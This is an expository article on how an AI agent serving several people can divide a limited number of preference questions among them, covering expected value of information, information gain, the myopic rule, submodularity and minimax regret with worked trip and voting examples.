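# Whose preferences to ask about: dividing a limited number of questions among the people one AI agent serves

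## One agent, several people and too few questions

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them questions. Economists, decision analysts and computer scientists study it because a system that decides on someone's behalf has to know something about what that person prefers, and because people find it hard and tiring to state their preferences in full. Boutilier (2002) points out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that a system can usually make an optimal decision with only part of this information. It can ignore the user's feelings about outcomes that cannot occur, as well as relevant information that would not improve the decision enough to justify the effort of obtaining it.

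Much of the research on AI assistants concerns a single user. But an AI agent that books a team's trip or draws up a shortlist for a hiring committee serves several people, who may want different things. It has to decide whom to ask as well as what to ask, and it usually has time for far fewer questions than it would need to learn what each person wants.

### Basic terms

A **principal** is a person the agent acts for and whose preferences count in its decisions. The word comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent. Anthropic uses it more widely in the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave, where the principals are Anthropic itself, the businesses that build on its models and the end users. Writers on voting call these people voters or, confusingly, agents.

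A principal's **utility** for an option is a number that measures how good the option is for that person. When there are only two options, only the difference between their utilities matters. This difference is the **preference margin**, and it is negative if the principal prefers the second option.

A **query** is one question to one principal about his or her preferences. It can be simple, such as "lake or city?". Boutilier uses a more formal type, the standard gamble, in which the user chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery that yields the best possible outcome with probability *l* and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, choosing the certain outcome shows that its utility is at least *l*.

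An answer only probably shows what a person prefers, since people misread questions and change their minds. An **answer model** gives the probability of each possible answer for a principal with given true utilities. In Boutilier's version, each type of query has fixed rates of false yeses and false noes. The agent's **belief** is its probability distribution over the principals' possible utilities, which it updates by Bayes' rule after each answer. Suppose the agent thinks Ben is equally likely to prefer the lake or the city, and Ben answers correctly nine times in ten. When he answers "lake", the probability that he prefers it rises from 50% to 90%.

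The **elicitation budget** is the total number, or total cost, of queries the agent may make. Some authors split it. For example, *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of opinion surveys, limits both the number of questions and the number of respondents.

Finally, a **welfare function** combines the principals' utilities into one score for each option. The most common choice is the sum. Another is the minimum, which scores an option by the worst-off principal's utility. Under the sum, an option worth 9 to one person and 1 to another beats an option worth 4 to each, but under the minimum it loses. The sum also requires that a point of utility mean the same for everyone, which no questionnaire can guarantee. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) address this in part of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* by assuming that each person's utilities over all the options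 add up to 1. This puts everyone on one scale, but it rules out the possibility that some people care more than others about the whole matter.

### A formal statement for language-model agents

Today's language models learn mostly from conversations with a single user. The usual chat format has one slot for the user, and training on human feedback typically reduces everyone's preferences to one reward score. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, start from this limitation and write the task of an agent with *N* principals as

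$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,U_i(a)\qquad\text{subject to } a\in\mathcal{F}.$$

Here *a* is an action, such as a reply, a tool call or a decision to disclose something. *U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is the action's utility for principal *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that principal's weight. The utility also depends on the principal's authority and private information. The set *F* contains the actions that the rules permit. An action outside *F* might satisfy a junior employee's request at the expense of a superior's conflicting request, or pass one principal's private information to somebody who has no right to it. With equal weights and no such rules, the formula reduces to the unweighted sum of utilities.

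The formula allows for preference learning, but the experiments do not use it. Yang and colleagues tested 26 language models, which often failed when users' requests conflicted. The tests covered three special cases in which the weights, the utilities and the permitted actions are "fixed by construction rather than elicited or learned". In the first, the agent must resolve conflicting instructions by rank. In the second, it must follow a list of who may see which document. In the third, it must schedule a meeting that certain people have to be able to attend, giving everyone equal weight. The agent may have to ask participants for their full availability, but it does so to collect every constraint it needs and never has to judge how much a 9 o'clock start matters to one person compared with another. Yang and colleagues leave the general aggregation of preferences to future work.

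If the utilities are unknown, somebody has to find them out before the agent can maximise anything. With only a few questions, the agent will have to act without knowing some of the utilities, but it can choose which ones to leave unknown.

### A trip for three

Suppose an agent has to book a team trip for Ana, Ben and Chloe, either to a lake or to a city, and it maximises the sum of their utilities. It does not know each person's margin, which is their utility from the lake minus their utility from the city, but it has narrowed each margin down to two equally likely values.

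| Principal | Margin if he or she prefers the lake | Margin if he or she prefers the city |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | −1 |
| Ben | +4 | −4 |
| Chloe | +0.5 | −0.5 |

All three margins are on the same scale, and the agent can't infer anything about one person's margin from another's. The lake is the better choice if the three true margins add up to more than zero, and the city is better if they add up to less. Each person's margin has only one possible value on either side of zero, so a truthful answer to "lake or city?" is enough to determine it exactly. The agent has to book before it can ask everyone.

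### The allocation problem

At each step the agent either picks one principal and a question to ask them, or stops asking and chooses an option. The allocation problem is to make this choice well at every step, given the agent's current belief and remaining budget.

Boutilier stated the one-user version as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for acting in stages when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the user's utility function, which stays the same throughout. A query changes only the agent's belief, and a decision ends the process. To extend this to several principals, one replaces the query by a pair (*i*, *q*) of principal and question, and the user's utility by the welfare function *W*. Let *P* be the current belief, *b* the remaining budget, *c*(*i*, *q*) the cost of a query and *P<sub>r</sub>* the belief after answer *r*. The best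 expected welfare the agent can achieve is then

$$V(P,b)=\max\Big\{\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_P[W(a)],\ \max_{(i,q):\,c(i,q)\le b}\ \sum_{r}\Pr(r\mid i,q,P)\;V\big(P_r,\,b-c(i,q)\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the expected welfare of acting immediately. The second is the expected welfare of asking the best available question and then continuing optimally with the remaining budget.

This version treats the budget as a hard limit and attaches no penalty to questions within it, so the agent has no reason to stop early unless no further answer could change its choice. Boutilier instead assigns a penalty to each question and weighs it against the quality of the decision, so stopping can be right even when many questions remain. Chajewska et al. (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, stop when the expected loss from their recommendation falls below a threshold set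 in advance. Shah and Yu (2026), in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*, study elections and keep asking until the remaining preferences could not change the winner.

Researchers were choosing the person and the question together before language-model agents existed. In vote elicitation, a voting centre traditionally selects one voter at each stage and asks for part of her preferences, according to *Lie on the Fly* (2019). In *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018), Zhao, Li and colleagues set a separate cost for each pair of person and question. Their procedure asks the question with the most expected information per unit of cost, uses the answer to update the belief about people's preferences, and repeats until the remaining money can't cover another question.

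That procedure looks only one question ahead because the number of possibilities grows quickly with each further question. With ten principals, five possible questions for each, and two possible answers to every question, the agent has 100 combinations of person, question and answer to consider at the first step, and a million sequences of them after three. Solving the equation exactly is therefore feasible only for very small cases.

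### What a second principal changes

An agent with one user already has to choose between asking and acting. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that work with a single simulated user, includes a step where the agent must explicitly decide between the two. An agent with several users must also choose whom to ask. This multiplies the number of possible questions and, more importantly, changes how much an answer is worth.

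With several principals, an answer improves the outcome only if it changes the joint decision. A person can reveal a strong preference without changing the decision, because the others outweigh it. Shah and Yu give an example with 101 voters and 50 candidates. It uses the Borda count, in which a voter's favourite gets 49 points, the next 48, and so on down to 0. Suppose 50 voters rank candidate A first and B second, another 50 rank B first and A second, and the last voter puts both at the very bottom, with A just above B. After everyone has named their top two candidates, A and B are tied and nobody else can win, so only the last voter's remaining answers can affect the result. An algorithm that keeps questioning every voter, rank by rank, needs 4,949 queries to find the winner, while one that continues with only the last voter needs about 250. Shah and Yu therefore propose an algorithm that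 stops questioning voters once they have ranked every candidate who can still win.

An agent that serves several people also needs to know more than each person's favourite option, which is enough when it serves only one. Fickinger and colleagues model a robot that repeatedly either watches one of several people choose an action or chooses an action itself. They prove that if people always pick their favourite and the robot first watches and then settles on one action, it can serve a single person perfectly, but for some groups its losses keep growing in proportion to time. For example, one person might value *x* at 0.51, *z* at 0.49 and *y* at 0, while another values *y* at 0.51, *z* at 0.49 and *x* at 0. The total value is 0.98 for *z* and 0.51 for each of the other two, but neither person ever picks *z*, so the robot can't tell from their choices that *z* is best for the pair.

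Honesty is also harder to take for granted with several people. A single user wants the agent to learn his preferences correctly, but a member of a group may do better by misleading it. If Ana could name any margin, she would get her way by claiming 100. Fickinger and colleagues examine when people are deterred from misleading the agent by what they would lose in acting out a false preference. Most elicitation theory assumes sincere answers, and so does the example of the trip for three.

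An agent can use its questions efficiently and still treat people unequally. Boutilier's query cost includes the mental effort of answering. A single user who makes that effort also gets the better decision, but in a group the benefit may go to someone else. Zhao and colleagues describe a hiring decision in which the system questions ordinary employees for the benefit of a separate group of decision-makers, whose preferences it predicts from the answers. Even when every respondent is a principal, a truthful answer that raises total welfare can make some of them worse off. If Ben's answer moves the trip from the lake to the city, whoever wanted the lake would have been better off had the agent never asked him.

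### One decision or many

How an agent should divide its questions depends on what it will use the answers for. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013), in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, distinguish "social choice", which aims at one joint decision for everybody, from "personalized choice", which aims to learn an individual's preferences. In their model, a person's utility for an option has three parts: the option's common appeal to everyone, a part that depends on how its attributes suit that person's attributes (a low price may matter more to people on low salaries), and random noise. For social choice, they try to become as certain as possible about the common appeal. They measure this certainty by dividing the estimated difference between two options by its standard deviation, and using the pair with the lowest ratio. For personalized choice, they apply the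 same measure to the common and personal parts together. A question that shows how tastes vary with salary may therefore be valuable for personalized choice but nearly useless for social choice.

It is less clear how far the two aims diverge in practice. Azari Soufiani and colleagues found the personalized measure too hard to compute for a whole population, so in their experiments they used the joint measure for individual rankings as well, and to their surprise it worked well. But they fitted one shared model to everybody, which explained individual differences entirely by recorded attributes. Where people differ in ways those attributes don't capture, there is less reason to expect the joint measure to work as well for individual rankings.

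Ding and colleagues pursue only the second aim. They judge their method by how well it predicts every member's answers to held-out questions. This measure involves no joint decision, so a member whose view could never change the outcome of a vote counts as much as one who casts the deciding vote.

The aims also differ over time, because a question that isn't worth asking for today's decision may be worth asking for the next twenty. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question that carries a penalty of 0.15 and improves each later task that uses the answer by 0.05. An agent that considers only the current task never asks it, although four uses would bring a total gain of 0.20. In the paper's simulated benchmark, 34.4% of the missing preferences worth asking about over 20 tasks were of this kind. An agent that valued questions by the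 current task alone acquired 5.1% of these preferences, compared with 80.3% under the paper's own rule, which adds up the expected later uses. The users were artificial and there was only one per agent, so we can't assume these percentages hold for real teams, but the reasoning about reuse applies to any agent that remembers what people tell it.

If the agent is planning only this trip, it needs to know only whether the three margins add up to more or less than zero, and it should ask the person whose answer is most likely to change that. If it will also choose the team's restaurants, set its meeting times and plan next year's trip, it has a reason to question people whose answers would not affect this trip.

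## What one question to one person is worth

Suppose the agent has time to ask only one person about the trip. Ana and Ben are each as likely to want the city as the lake, and either could move the booking to the city by saying so, so their answers are equally likely to change the booking. Asking Ben is worth more because his answer could prevent a larger mistake. If the agent books the lake, the team is worse off by 3 on average if Ben turns out to want the city, but only by 1 if Ana does. The **expected value of information** (EVOI) of a question takes into account both the chance that an answer changes the decision and how much the change improves it.

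### Where the measure comes from

EVOI is older than research on preference elicitation. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016), a paper on choosing which measurements to make, credits the groundwork in decision theory to Howard, whose article *Information Value Theory* appeared in 1966. The 2016 paper also names Raiffa and Schlaifer, who defined the value of measuring options of uncertain quality before choosing one.

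Chajewska et al. used Howard's information value theory to choose questions about preferences. They treated a person's utilities as random quantities and estimated their distribution from the utilities of similar people. The theory then gives the value of a question about preferences, as it does for any other measurement.

Chajewska et al. tried this on prenatal diagnosis. The available tests for Down's syndrome increase the risk of miscarriage. The usual advice was that every woman over 35 should have one, although the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about the possible outcomes. They simulated interviews using the utility functions of 51 pregnant women. Their model had 108 outcomes, but with the looser of two stopping thresholds the procedure needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age. The average loss from an imperfect recommendation was between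 0.01 and 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, but in some cases the loss was much larger, up to 0.28.

Boutilier later defined EVOI for answers that may be wrong, and counted a query as worthwhile if its EVOI is greater than its cost.

### The calculation

In the notation of the allocation problem, the EVOI of asking principal *i* question *q* is

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(i,q)=\sum_{r}\Pr(r\mid i,q,P)\,\max_{a}\mathbb{E}_{P_r}[W(a)]\;-\;\max_{a}\mathbb{E}_{P}[W(a)].$$

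The last term is the expected welfare of the best option now. The sum is the expected welfare of the best option after the answer, averaged over the answers the agent might hear. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for a recommender system, with a single user's utility in place of *W*.

In the trip example, we can count the city as 0, so the lake is worth the sum of the three margins. Ana's expected margin is +1, halfway between +3 and −1, and Ben's and Chloe's are both 0. If the agent asks no question, the lake's expected value is 1, so the agent books it.

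Now suppose the agent asks Ben. Half the time he says "lake", which makes his margin +4 and the lake worth 5. The other half he says "city", which makes the lake worth −3, so the agent books the city and gets 0. The average of 5 and 0 is 2.5. This is 1.5 more than the agent can expect without asking, so the EVOI of asking Ben is 1.5. The same calculation for the others gives:

| Person asked | Lake's value if the answer is "lake" | Lake's value if the answer is "city" | Average value of the best option | EVOI |
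|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 1 | – |
| Ben | 5 (book lake) | −3 (book city) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Ana | 3 (book lake) | −1 (book city) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chloe | 1.5 (book lake) | 0.5 (book lake) | 1 | 0 |

With two options, a quicker way to get these numbers is to multiply the probability that an answer changes the decision by the average gain from changing it. This is ½ × 3 for Ben and ½ × 1 for Ana. No answer from Chloe changes the decision, so her EVOI is 0. EVOI calculated from the agent's own beliefs is never negative, because the agent can always ignore an answer and keep its original choice.

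Once Ben has answered, no further question can change the decision. If he wants the lake, the lake still leads by 2.5 even if both of the others want the city. If he wants the city, the city still leads by 0.5 even if both of the others want the lake. The agent should therefore ask Ben and then book, even if it has time for more questions.

### What makes an answer valuable

Ben's answer is valuable partly because the agent can't predict it. If the agent were already 90% sure that he prefers the lake, his answer would change the booking only one time in ten, and the EVOI of asking him would fall from 1.5 to 0.3. Chloe's preference is just as uncertain as Ben's, but she has much less at stake.

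The agent multiplies each person's margin by their weight before adding the results, so halving the weight has the same effect as halving the margin. If the agent halves Ben's weight, his margin of ±4 counts as ±2 and his EVOI falls to 0.5, the same as Ana's. Chloe's answer would be worth nothing unless the agent gave her more than twice the weight of the others. A person's EVOI can therefore be low because they care little about the decision or because the agent gives little weight to how much they care.

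EVOI also depends on what the agent believes about everyone else. If it already knows that Ana wants the lake, the lake is worth 3 before Ben answers. If Ben then answers "city", the outcome improves by only 1, so his EVOI is 0.5. If the agent knows instead that Ana wants the city, his EVOI is 1.5. The agent therefore has to recalculate everyone's EVOI after each answer.

The value of a question can also depend on people outside the group. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, describe an agent that negotiates energy deals with a neighbour on behalf of a user called Alice. It can offer a deal whose value to her it knows, say 0.7, or one that is worth anything from 0.5 to 1 to her. If the neighbour refuses one, it can offer the other. Suppose the agent can first ask Alice whether the uncertain deal is worth more than 0.75 to her. Her answer can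 only change which deal it offers first, and the order matters only if the neighbour would accept either one. If she says no, the uncertain deal is worth 0.625 on average, so offering the known deal first gains 0.075. She would say no half the time, so the question is worth 0.0375 if the neighbour is sure to accept whichever deal comes first. If he accepts each deal with probability ½, independently, the question is worth less than 0.01.

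### Information gain

Another way to choose questions is by **information gain**, the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. For a quantity whose possible values have probabilities *p<sub>k</sub>*, this is

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

A margin with two equally likely values has an entropy of one bit, and a truthful answer to "lake or city?" reduces it to zero. Asking Ana, Ben or Chloe therefore gives the same information gain of one bit, so an agent that chooses whom to ask by information gain has no reason to ask Ben rather than Chloe.

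Choosing whom to ask by expected information gain can even favor Chloe over Ben. If the agent thinks Ben is 60% likely to want the lake, his answer is expected to provide only 0.97 bits, less than Chloe's, but its EVOI is still 1.2, while hers is still 0.

The two measures can also rank questions to the same person differently. Suppose Ben's margin could be anything from −4 to +4, all equally likely, and the lake is worth 1 before he answers. Asking whether he prefers the city splits the range in half, which gives one bit and an EVOI of 0.5. Asking whether he prefers the city *by more than 1* gives slightly less information, about 0.95 bits, but has a higher EVOI, 0.56. The lake and the city tie at a margin of −1, so the agent learns everything about Ben that matters for the booking from his answer to the second question. Chajewska et al. proved more generally that, for a single user whose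 utilities for different outcomes are independent, the best threshold to ask about is always one at which two courses of action are equally good. In a group, that threshold depends on the other people, so the agent has to consider Ana and Chloe even when deciding how to word its question to Ben.

For a known decision, then, EVOI is the better guide because, as Vendrov and colleagues explain, "often only a small amount of information is decision-relevant". Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, also conclude that decision-based criteria can often produce better questions than entropy-based ones.

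Information gain makes more sense when the agent doesn't yet know what it will use the answers for, or when learning each person's preferences is itself the goal. It is also often easier to compute. To choose a question by EVOI, the agent has to work out the best option after every possible answer to every question it might ask. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's experiments, with 506 products, finding the best question exactly took two weeks.

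Their shortcut took 0.05 seconds. It starts with a question such as "which of these products do you like best?", works out what the system should recommend after each possible reply, and uses those recommendations as the products in a new question, repeating until the products stop changing. The method relies on a mathematical link between a good set of recommendations and a good question, which assumes that the user picks the option the system is trying to find. This assumption doesn't hold for a group, because Ben picks his own favourite trip rather than the one with the highest total welfare, so an agent with several principals can't count on the shortcut.

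### When no single question is worth asking

The calculations so far have followed the **myopic rule**, which picks each question as if it were the last. The rule was good enough for the trip because Ben's answer settled the decision. It fails when the favourite option is so far ahead that no single person's answer could change the decision, but several people's answers together could.

Suppose the agent knows that most of a team favours the lake over the city, by a total of 1.5. Two newcomers have yet to answer, and each has a margin of either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Whichever newcomer the agent asks, the lake will still lead, by either 2.5 or 0.5, so each question has an EVOI of 0 and an agent following the myopic rule asks neither. But with probability ¼ both newcomers want the city, and then choosing the lake loses 0.5. An agent that hears both answers can avoid this loss, so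 the two answers together are worth ¼ × 0.5 = 0.125.

The equation for the allocation problem handles this case correctly because it includes the value of continuing. An agent with two questions left asks one newcomer and books the lake if the answer is "lake". If the answer is "city", the other newcomer's answer becomes worth 0.25, so the agent asks for it. The myopic rule doesn't ask the first question because it ignores the value that question can give the second.

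The problem can become more serious in larger groups. With ten such newcomers instead of two, each question on its own is still worth 0, but all ten answers together are worth about 0.67. An agent that stops as soon as every EVOI is 0 would stop immediately. Shah and Yu's rule for elections avoids this error by stopping only when the remaining preferences could not change the winner. The stopping rule of Chajewska et al. is based on the expected loss from deciding now, which is 0.125 with two newcomers, so it also avoids the error if its threshold is low enough. But neither rule determines whom the agent should ask next when every EVOI is 0.

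The same thing can happen with a single user. In an example by Boutilier, six outcomes form a ring, and the user likes two neighbouring ones very much (utility between 0.9 and 1) and the other four hardly at all (between 0 and 0.1). The system doesn't know which two she likes. For each neighbouring pair, there is a decision that leads to one of its two outcomes with equal probability. There is also a safe decision worth about 0.75. If the user reveals that she likes one particular outcome, two pairs remain possible, and the best gamble is worth 0.725 on average. That is slightly less than the safe decision, so no single question has any value. Under the myopic rule, the system therefore makes the safe decision without asking anything, even though a second question can identify the pair and allow a decision worth about 0.95.

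How often this happens in practice is less clear. In *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015) state that the myopic use of EVOI is known to perform poorly, and they set out to replace it. Yet Chajewska et al. chose their questions myopically and needed only a few. Baarslag and Kaisers also report that their myopic agent still performed well when it could ask several questions. All three papers concern a single decision-maker or user, whose answer to one question can easily change what is best. One person's answer has less influence in a large group, so the myopic rule is more of a concern there.

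### Diminishing returns

Asking the most valuable question first and then repeating the procedure would be fairly safe if answers had diminishing returns. The formal name for this property is submodularity. A function *F* that assigns a value to every set of answers is **submodular** if

$$F(A\cup\{x\})-F(A)\ \ge\ F(B\cup\{x\})-F(B)\qquad\text{whenever } A\subseteq B \text{ and } x\notin B.$$

A new answer *x* adds at least as much to a small set of answers *A* as to a larger set *B* that contains *A*.

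An agent that always adds the question with the greatest immediate gain achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the value of the best possible set of the same size, provided that *F* is submodular, starts at zero and never falls as the set grows, and that every question counts equally toward the limit. The theorem is by Nemhauser and co-workers. Krause and Guestrin (2005) explain it in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* and apply it to sensor placement, where a new reading usually helps less when many other sensors are already in use.

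In the trip for three, EVOI has diminishing returns. Ana's answer is worth 0.5 if she is asked first and nothing after Ben's, while Ben's is worth 1.5 if he is asked first and 1 on average after Ana's. With the two newcomers, returns increase, since the first answer adds nothing and the second adds 0.125. Krause and Guestrin (2009) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that EVOI is not submodular in general, even in quite simple probability models. Their intuition is that a decision-maker may need several observations to be convinced that changing action is right.

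Shperberg and Shimony (2017), in *Some Properties of Batch Value of Information in the Selection Problem*, identify conditions under which diminishing returns do hold. In their example, a buyer chooses between a case of wine of known quality 8 and two cases of uncertain quality. The first uncertain case is equally likely to be a 4 or a 10, and the second is equally likely to be a 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9. Testing the first is worth 1, because half the time the buyer gains 2. Testing the second is worth 0.2. Testing both is worth only 1.1, because finding a 9 doesn't help a buyer who has also found a 10. They prove that the value of testing is always submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, when the wines are independent of one another and the quality of the current favourite is known.

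A joint decision generally doesn't meet the conditions of this theorem. Each test in the wine example reveals the whole value of one option, but a question to Ben reveals only his part of the lake's value, not Ana's or Chloe's. It is like testing a wine's acidity but not its sweetness. Shperberg and Shimony note that submodularity fails when different measurements can reveal different features of the same item. So an agent that serves several people can't assume that its questions have diminishing returns, even if everyone's preferences are independent.

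One remedy is to value pairs of questions as well as single ones. Pairs would be enough for the two newcomers, but larger groups may need longer combinations, which soon become too numerous to check. Chen and colleagues instead replace EVOI with a related objective that, unlike EVOI, has a form of diminishing returns, so choosing one question at a time comes with a guarantee. They tested their method on problems including preference learning and preference elicitation, but not on dividing questions among several principals.

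### Counting later decisions

The EVOI formula covers a single decision, whereas Wang and colleagues also count the later uses of an answer. If every use brings the same gain, their rule makes a question worthwhile when

$$\text{expected number of uses}\;>\;\frac{\text{cost of asking}}{\text{gain per use}}.$$

Their question that costs 0.15 and gains 0.05 per use therefore needs more than three uses.

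The same reasoning could make Chloe the right person to ask. Suppose the agent will also book seven weekend trips for Chloe alone, each to a lake or a city, and her margin is the same as before. Without her answer, it can only guess. Knowing her preference is worth ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 per trip, or 1.75 for all seven. If the agent can ask only one question and won't use Ana's or Ben's answers again, it should ask Chloe, because 1.75 is more than the 1.5 from asking Ben. The team may then end up in the wrong place, but the expected total over all eight trips is higher.

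If the agent gets another question later, however, it should ask Ben today and Chloe before her first weekend away. Future uses make Chloe's answer worth having, but the agent doesn't need it yet. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction. They compared their method with an ideal planner that knew the users' hidden preferences and all their future tasks. For preferences that were worth asking about only because they would be used repeatedly, this planner never had to ask before the first task that used the answer.

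Their results also show how easily an agent can overvalue future uses. Over 20 tasks, the ideal planner acquired only 44.9% of these preferences, little more than half as many as their method did, but achieved a better net result. With a single task, their method had no advantage over valuing questions by the current task alone. Over ten tasks, its advantage in total net utility was 0.091, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Over 20 tasks, the advantage was 0.263 among users who had such preferences, which was significant.

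Replacing the language model's forecast of which kinds of task each user would have with the assumption that all kinds were equally likely also made almost no difference. The benchmark's tasks followed a regular design, though, so a good forecast may matter more for a real team in which some members travel or eat out much more often than others.

Information gain is a somewhat better guide when the agent has many decisions ahead, since more of what it learns will matter at some point. But some facts never affect any decision, and the benchmark included personal details of this kind, such as a favourite colour. When a language model chose its questions by judging which unknown facts were most worth knowing, it asked about all of these details. Counting the burden of all its questions, its users were worse off than if it had asked nothing.

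## Choosing whom to ask when the agent has no probabilities

To put a value on Ben's answer, the agent had to know how likely he was to want the city. An agent new to a team may have no sound basis for such a probability and may know only that Ben's margin lies between −4 and +4. It can still work out how badly each option could turn out and choose questions that limit the possible damage.

### Minimax regret

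The **regret** of an option is the welfare a group loses by getting it instead of the best option. The agent can't calculate the true regret without knowing everyone's preferences, but it can find the largest regret that fits the answers so far. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the set of all utilities the principals could have, given those answers, and let *W<sub>u</sub>* be the welfare function when their utilities are *u*. Then

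$$\mathrm{PMR}(a,a')=\max_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\big[W_u(a')-W_u(a)\big],\qquad \mathrm{MR}(a)=\max_{a'}\mathrm{PMR}(a,a'),\qquad \mathrm{MMR}=\min_a \mathrm{MR}(a).$$

The pairwise maximum regret, PMR(*a*, *a′*), is the most the group could lose by getting *a* rather than *a′*. The maximum regret, MR(*a*), is the most it could lose by getting *a* rather than any other option. The agent recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is called the **minimax regret**. When the minimax regret reaches zero, the recommended option is certain to be best or tied for best.

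Suppose the agent knows only that Ana's margin lies between −1 and 3, Ben's between −4 and 4, and Chloe's between −0.5 and 0.5. The city again counts as 0, so the lake is worth between −5.5 and 7.5. The team could lose up to 5.5 if the agent books the lake and up to 7.5 if it books the city. The agent therefore chooses the lake, with a minimax regret of 5.5.

Now suppose it can first ask one person whether his or her margin is positive.

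| Person asked | Minimax regret after "yes" | Minimax regret after "no" | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | – | 5.5 |
| Ben | 1.5 (book lake) | 3.5 (book city) | 3.5 |
| Ana | 4.5 (book lake) | 4.5 (book city) | 4.5 |
| Chloe | 5 (book lake) | 5.5 (book lake) | 5.5 |

Ben is the best person to ask, as he was under EVOI. The wording of the question matters too. Asking Ana whether her margin exceeds 1 doesn't guarantee any reduction in regret, because if she says no, the lake could be worth anything from −5.5 to 5.5, and either booking could lead to a regret of 5.5. For Ben, the best question is whether his margin exceeds −1, which reduces the regret to 2.5 whichever way he answers.

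Minimax regret does not depend on how likely the worst case is. If the agent learned that Ben was 90% likely to want the lake, the EVOI of asking him would fall, but the table would stay the same as long as a margin of −4 remained possible. Because the result depends entirely on the limits, an agent that cautiously set Ben's at −40 and +40 would concentrate its questions on him, however implausible those extremes were.

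Choosing the question with the best guarantee can also leave the agent with no reason to ask anything. Suppose Ben says that his margin is positive. The lake could still lose by 1.5, and asking anyone whether their margin exceeds some threshold can't guarantee a lower figure, because an unfavourable answer would leave the worst case unchanged. But asking could still settle the choice. If Ana said that her margin exceeded 0.5, the lake would be certain to be at least as good as the city.

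### Choosing a voter from the current worst case

Lu and Boutilier introduced minimax regret to voting in 2011 in *Robust Approximation and Incremental Elicitation in Voting Protocols*. They used it both to choose a winner from incomplete votes and to decide whom to question next. Their extended version, *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (2020), adds more voting rules and the selection of shortlists.

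Their agent stores each voter's answers as a partial ranking, which is a set of comparisons, such as "A over B", together with everything that follows from them. If a voter prefers A to B and B to C, the agent infers that she prefers A to C. Her possible preferences are all the complete rankings that agree with these comparisons.

With the Borda count, the agent doesn't have to check every complete ranking, which would take far too long. The total score is a sum over voters, so the agent can find each voter's worst case separately and add the results. To compare a recommended option with a rival, it fills in the rest of each voter's ranking to favour the rival as much as her answers allow.

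The option with the smallest maximum regret may be one that cannot win. Lu and Boutilier give an example in which each voter awards one point to each of her two favourite candidates. The smallest version has five voters. One gives her points to A and B, and another to B and C. The agent knows only that each of the other three has A or C as her favourite and that none of them has B in her top two. B therefore finishes with exactly 2 points, while A or C must get at least 3. The agent still recommends B, because B can trail the winner by at most 2 points, while A and C could each trail by 3. A group that accepts this recommendation knows that a better option exists, but not which one it is.

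Lu and Boutilier choose the next question with a heuristic called the current solution strategy. The agent takes the option it would recommend now and the rival that could beat it by the most. It then picks the voter and question that could reduce the rival's advantage the most.

Suppose there are ten options and a voter has not yet answered any questions. In the worst case she ranks the rival first and the recommended option last, which puts the recommended option 9 points behind. If the agent asks her to compare the two and she prefers the recommended option, her vote puts it at least 1 point ahead, so the worst case improves by 10 points. If she prefers the rival, the worst case stays the same. After that, the agent can ask her about other options that might lie between the two, since the number of options between them determines the size of the gap.

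The agent scores each possible question by the improvement a favourable answer would bring. It assumes the worst about preferences but the best about answers, so it can continue when no single answer guarantees an improvement. Lu and Boutilier prove that with Borda scoring, the agent never asks for a comparison it could already infer and eventually finds a winner. This way of scoring would work less well for questions about margins. Asking Ben whether his margin exceeds 3.9 would score highly because a "yes" would settle the booking, but he will probably say no.

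Lu and Boutilier also adapt the strategy to a rule that scores each option by the voter who ranks it lowest, which corresponds to using the minimum as the welfare function. Under this rule, even a favourable answer may achieve nothing. If two voters might both put the recommended option last, and the agent learns that one of them doesn't, the other still might. The agent then has to ask at random or choose a question that will help in later rounds.

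### How much it has to ask

Lu and Boutilier tested the strategy by generating voters' answers from real rankings. One dataset contained 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The other contained 3,662 ballots from Dublin North in Ireland's 2002 national election, each ranking all 12 candidates. The agent asked a voter either to compare two options or to name her next favourite, starting with her first choice. The table gives the average number of questions per voter the agent needed to be certain of a Borda winner.

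| Method | Sushi, comparisons | Dublin, comparisons | Sushi, next favourite | Dublin, next favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current solution strategy | 11.82 | 18.57 | 3.40 | 5.47 |
| Most new preferences | 20.64 | 31.82 | 4.18 | 6.91 |
| Random | 20.63 | 31.22 | 5.50 | 8.38 |
| Complete ranking by sorting | 25 | 33 | – | – |

The strategy needed 47% of the comparisons required for complete rankings in the sushi data and 56% in the Dublin data. The second method asks whichever question is sure to reveal the most new preferences, regardless of their relevance to the result. With comparisons, it did no better than asking at random. Information gain has the same weakness when the agent has one known decision to make.

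The last two columns show the benefit of choosing the right person more directly. When the agent can ask only for a voter's next favourite, choosing the voter also determines the question. The second method then amounts to taking turns, with everyone naming a first choice before anyone names a second. Compared with this equal division, the current solution strategy needed 19% fewer questions in the sushi data and 21% fewer in the Dublin data. Choosing voters at random was worse than taking turns. The averages don't show how unevenly the strategy spread its questions, so a few voters may have answered most of them.

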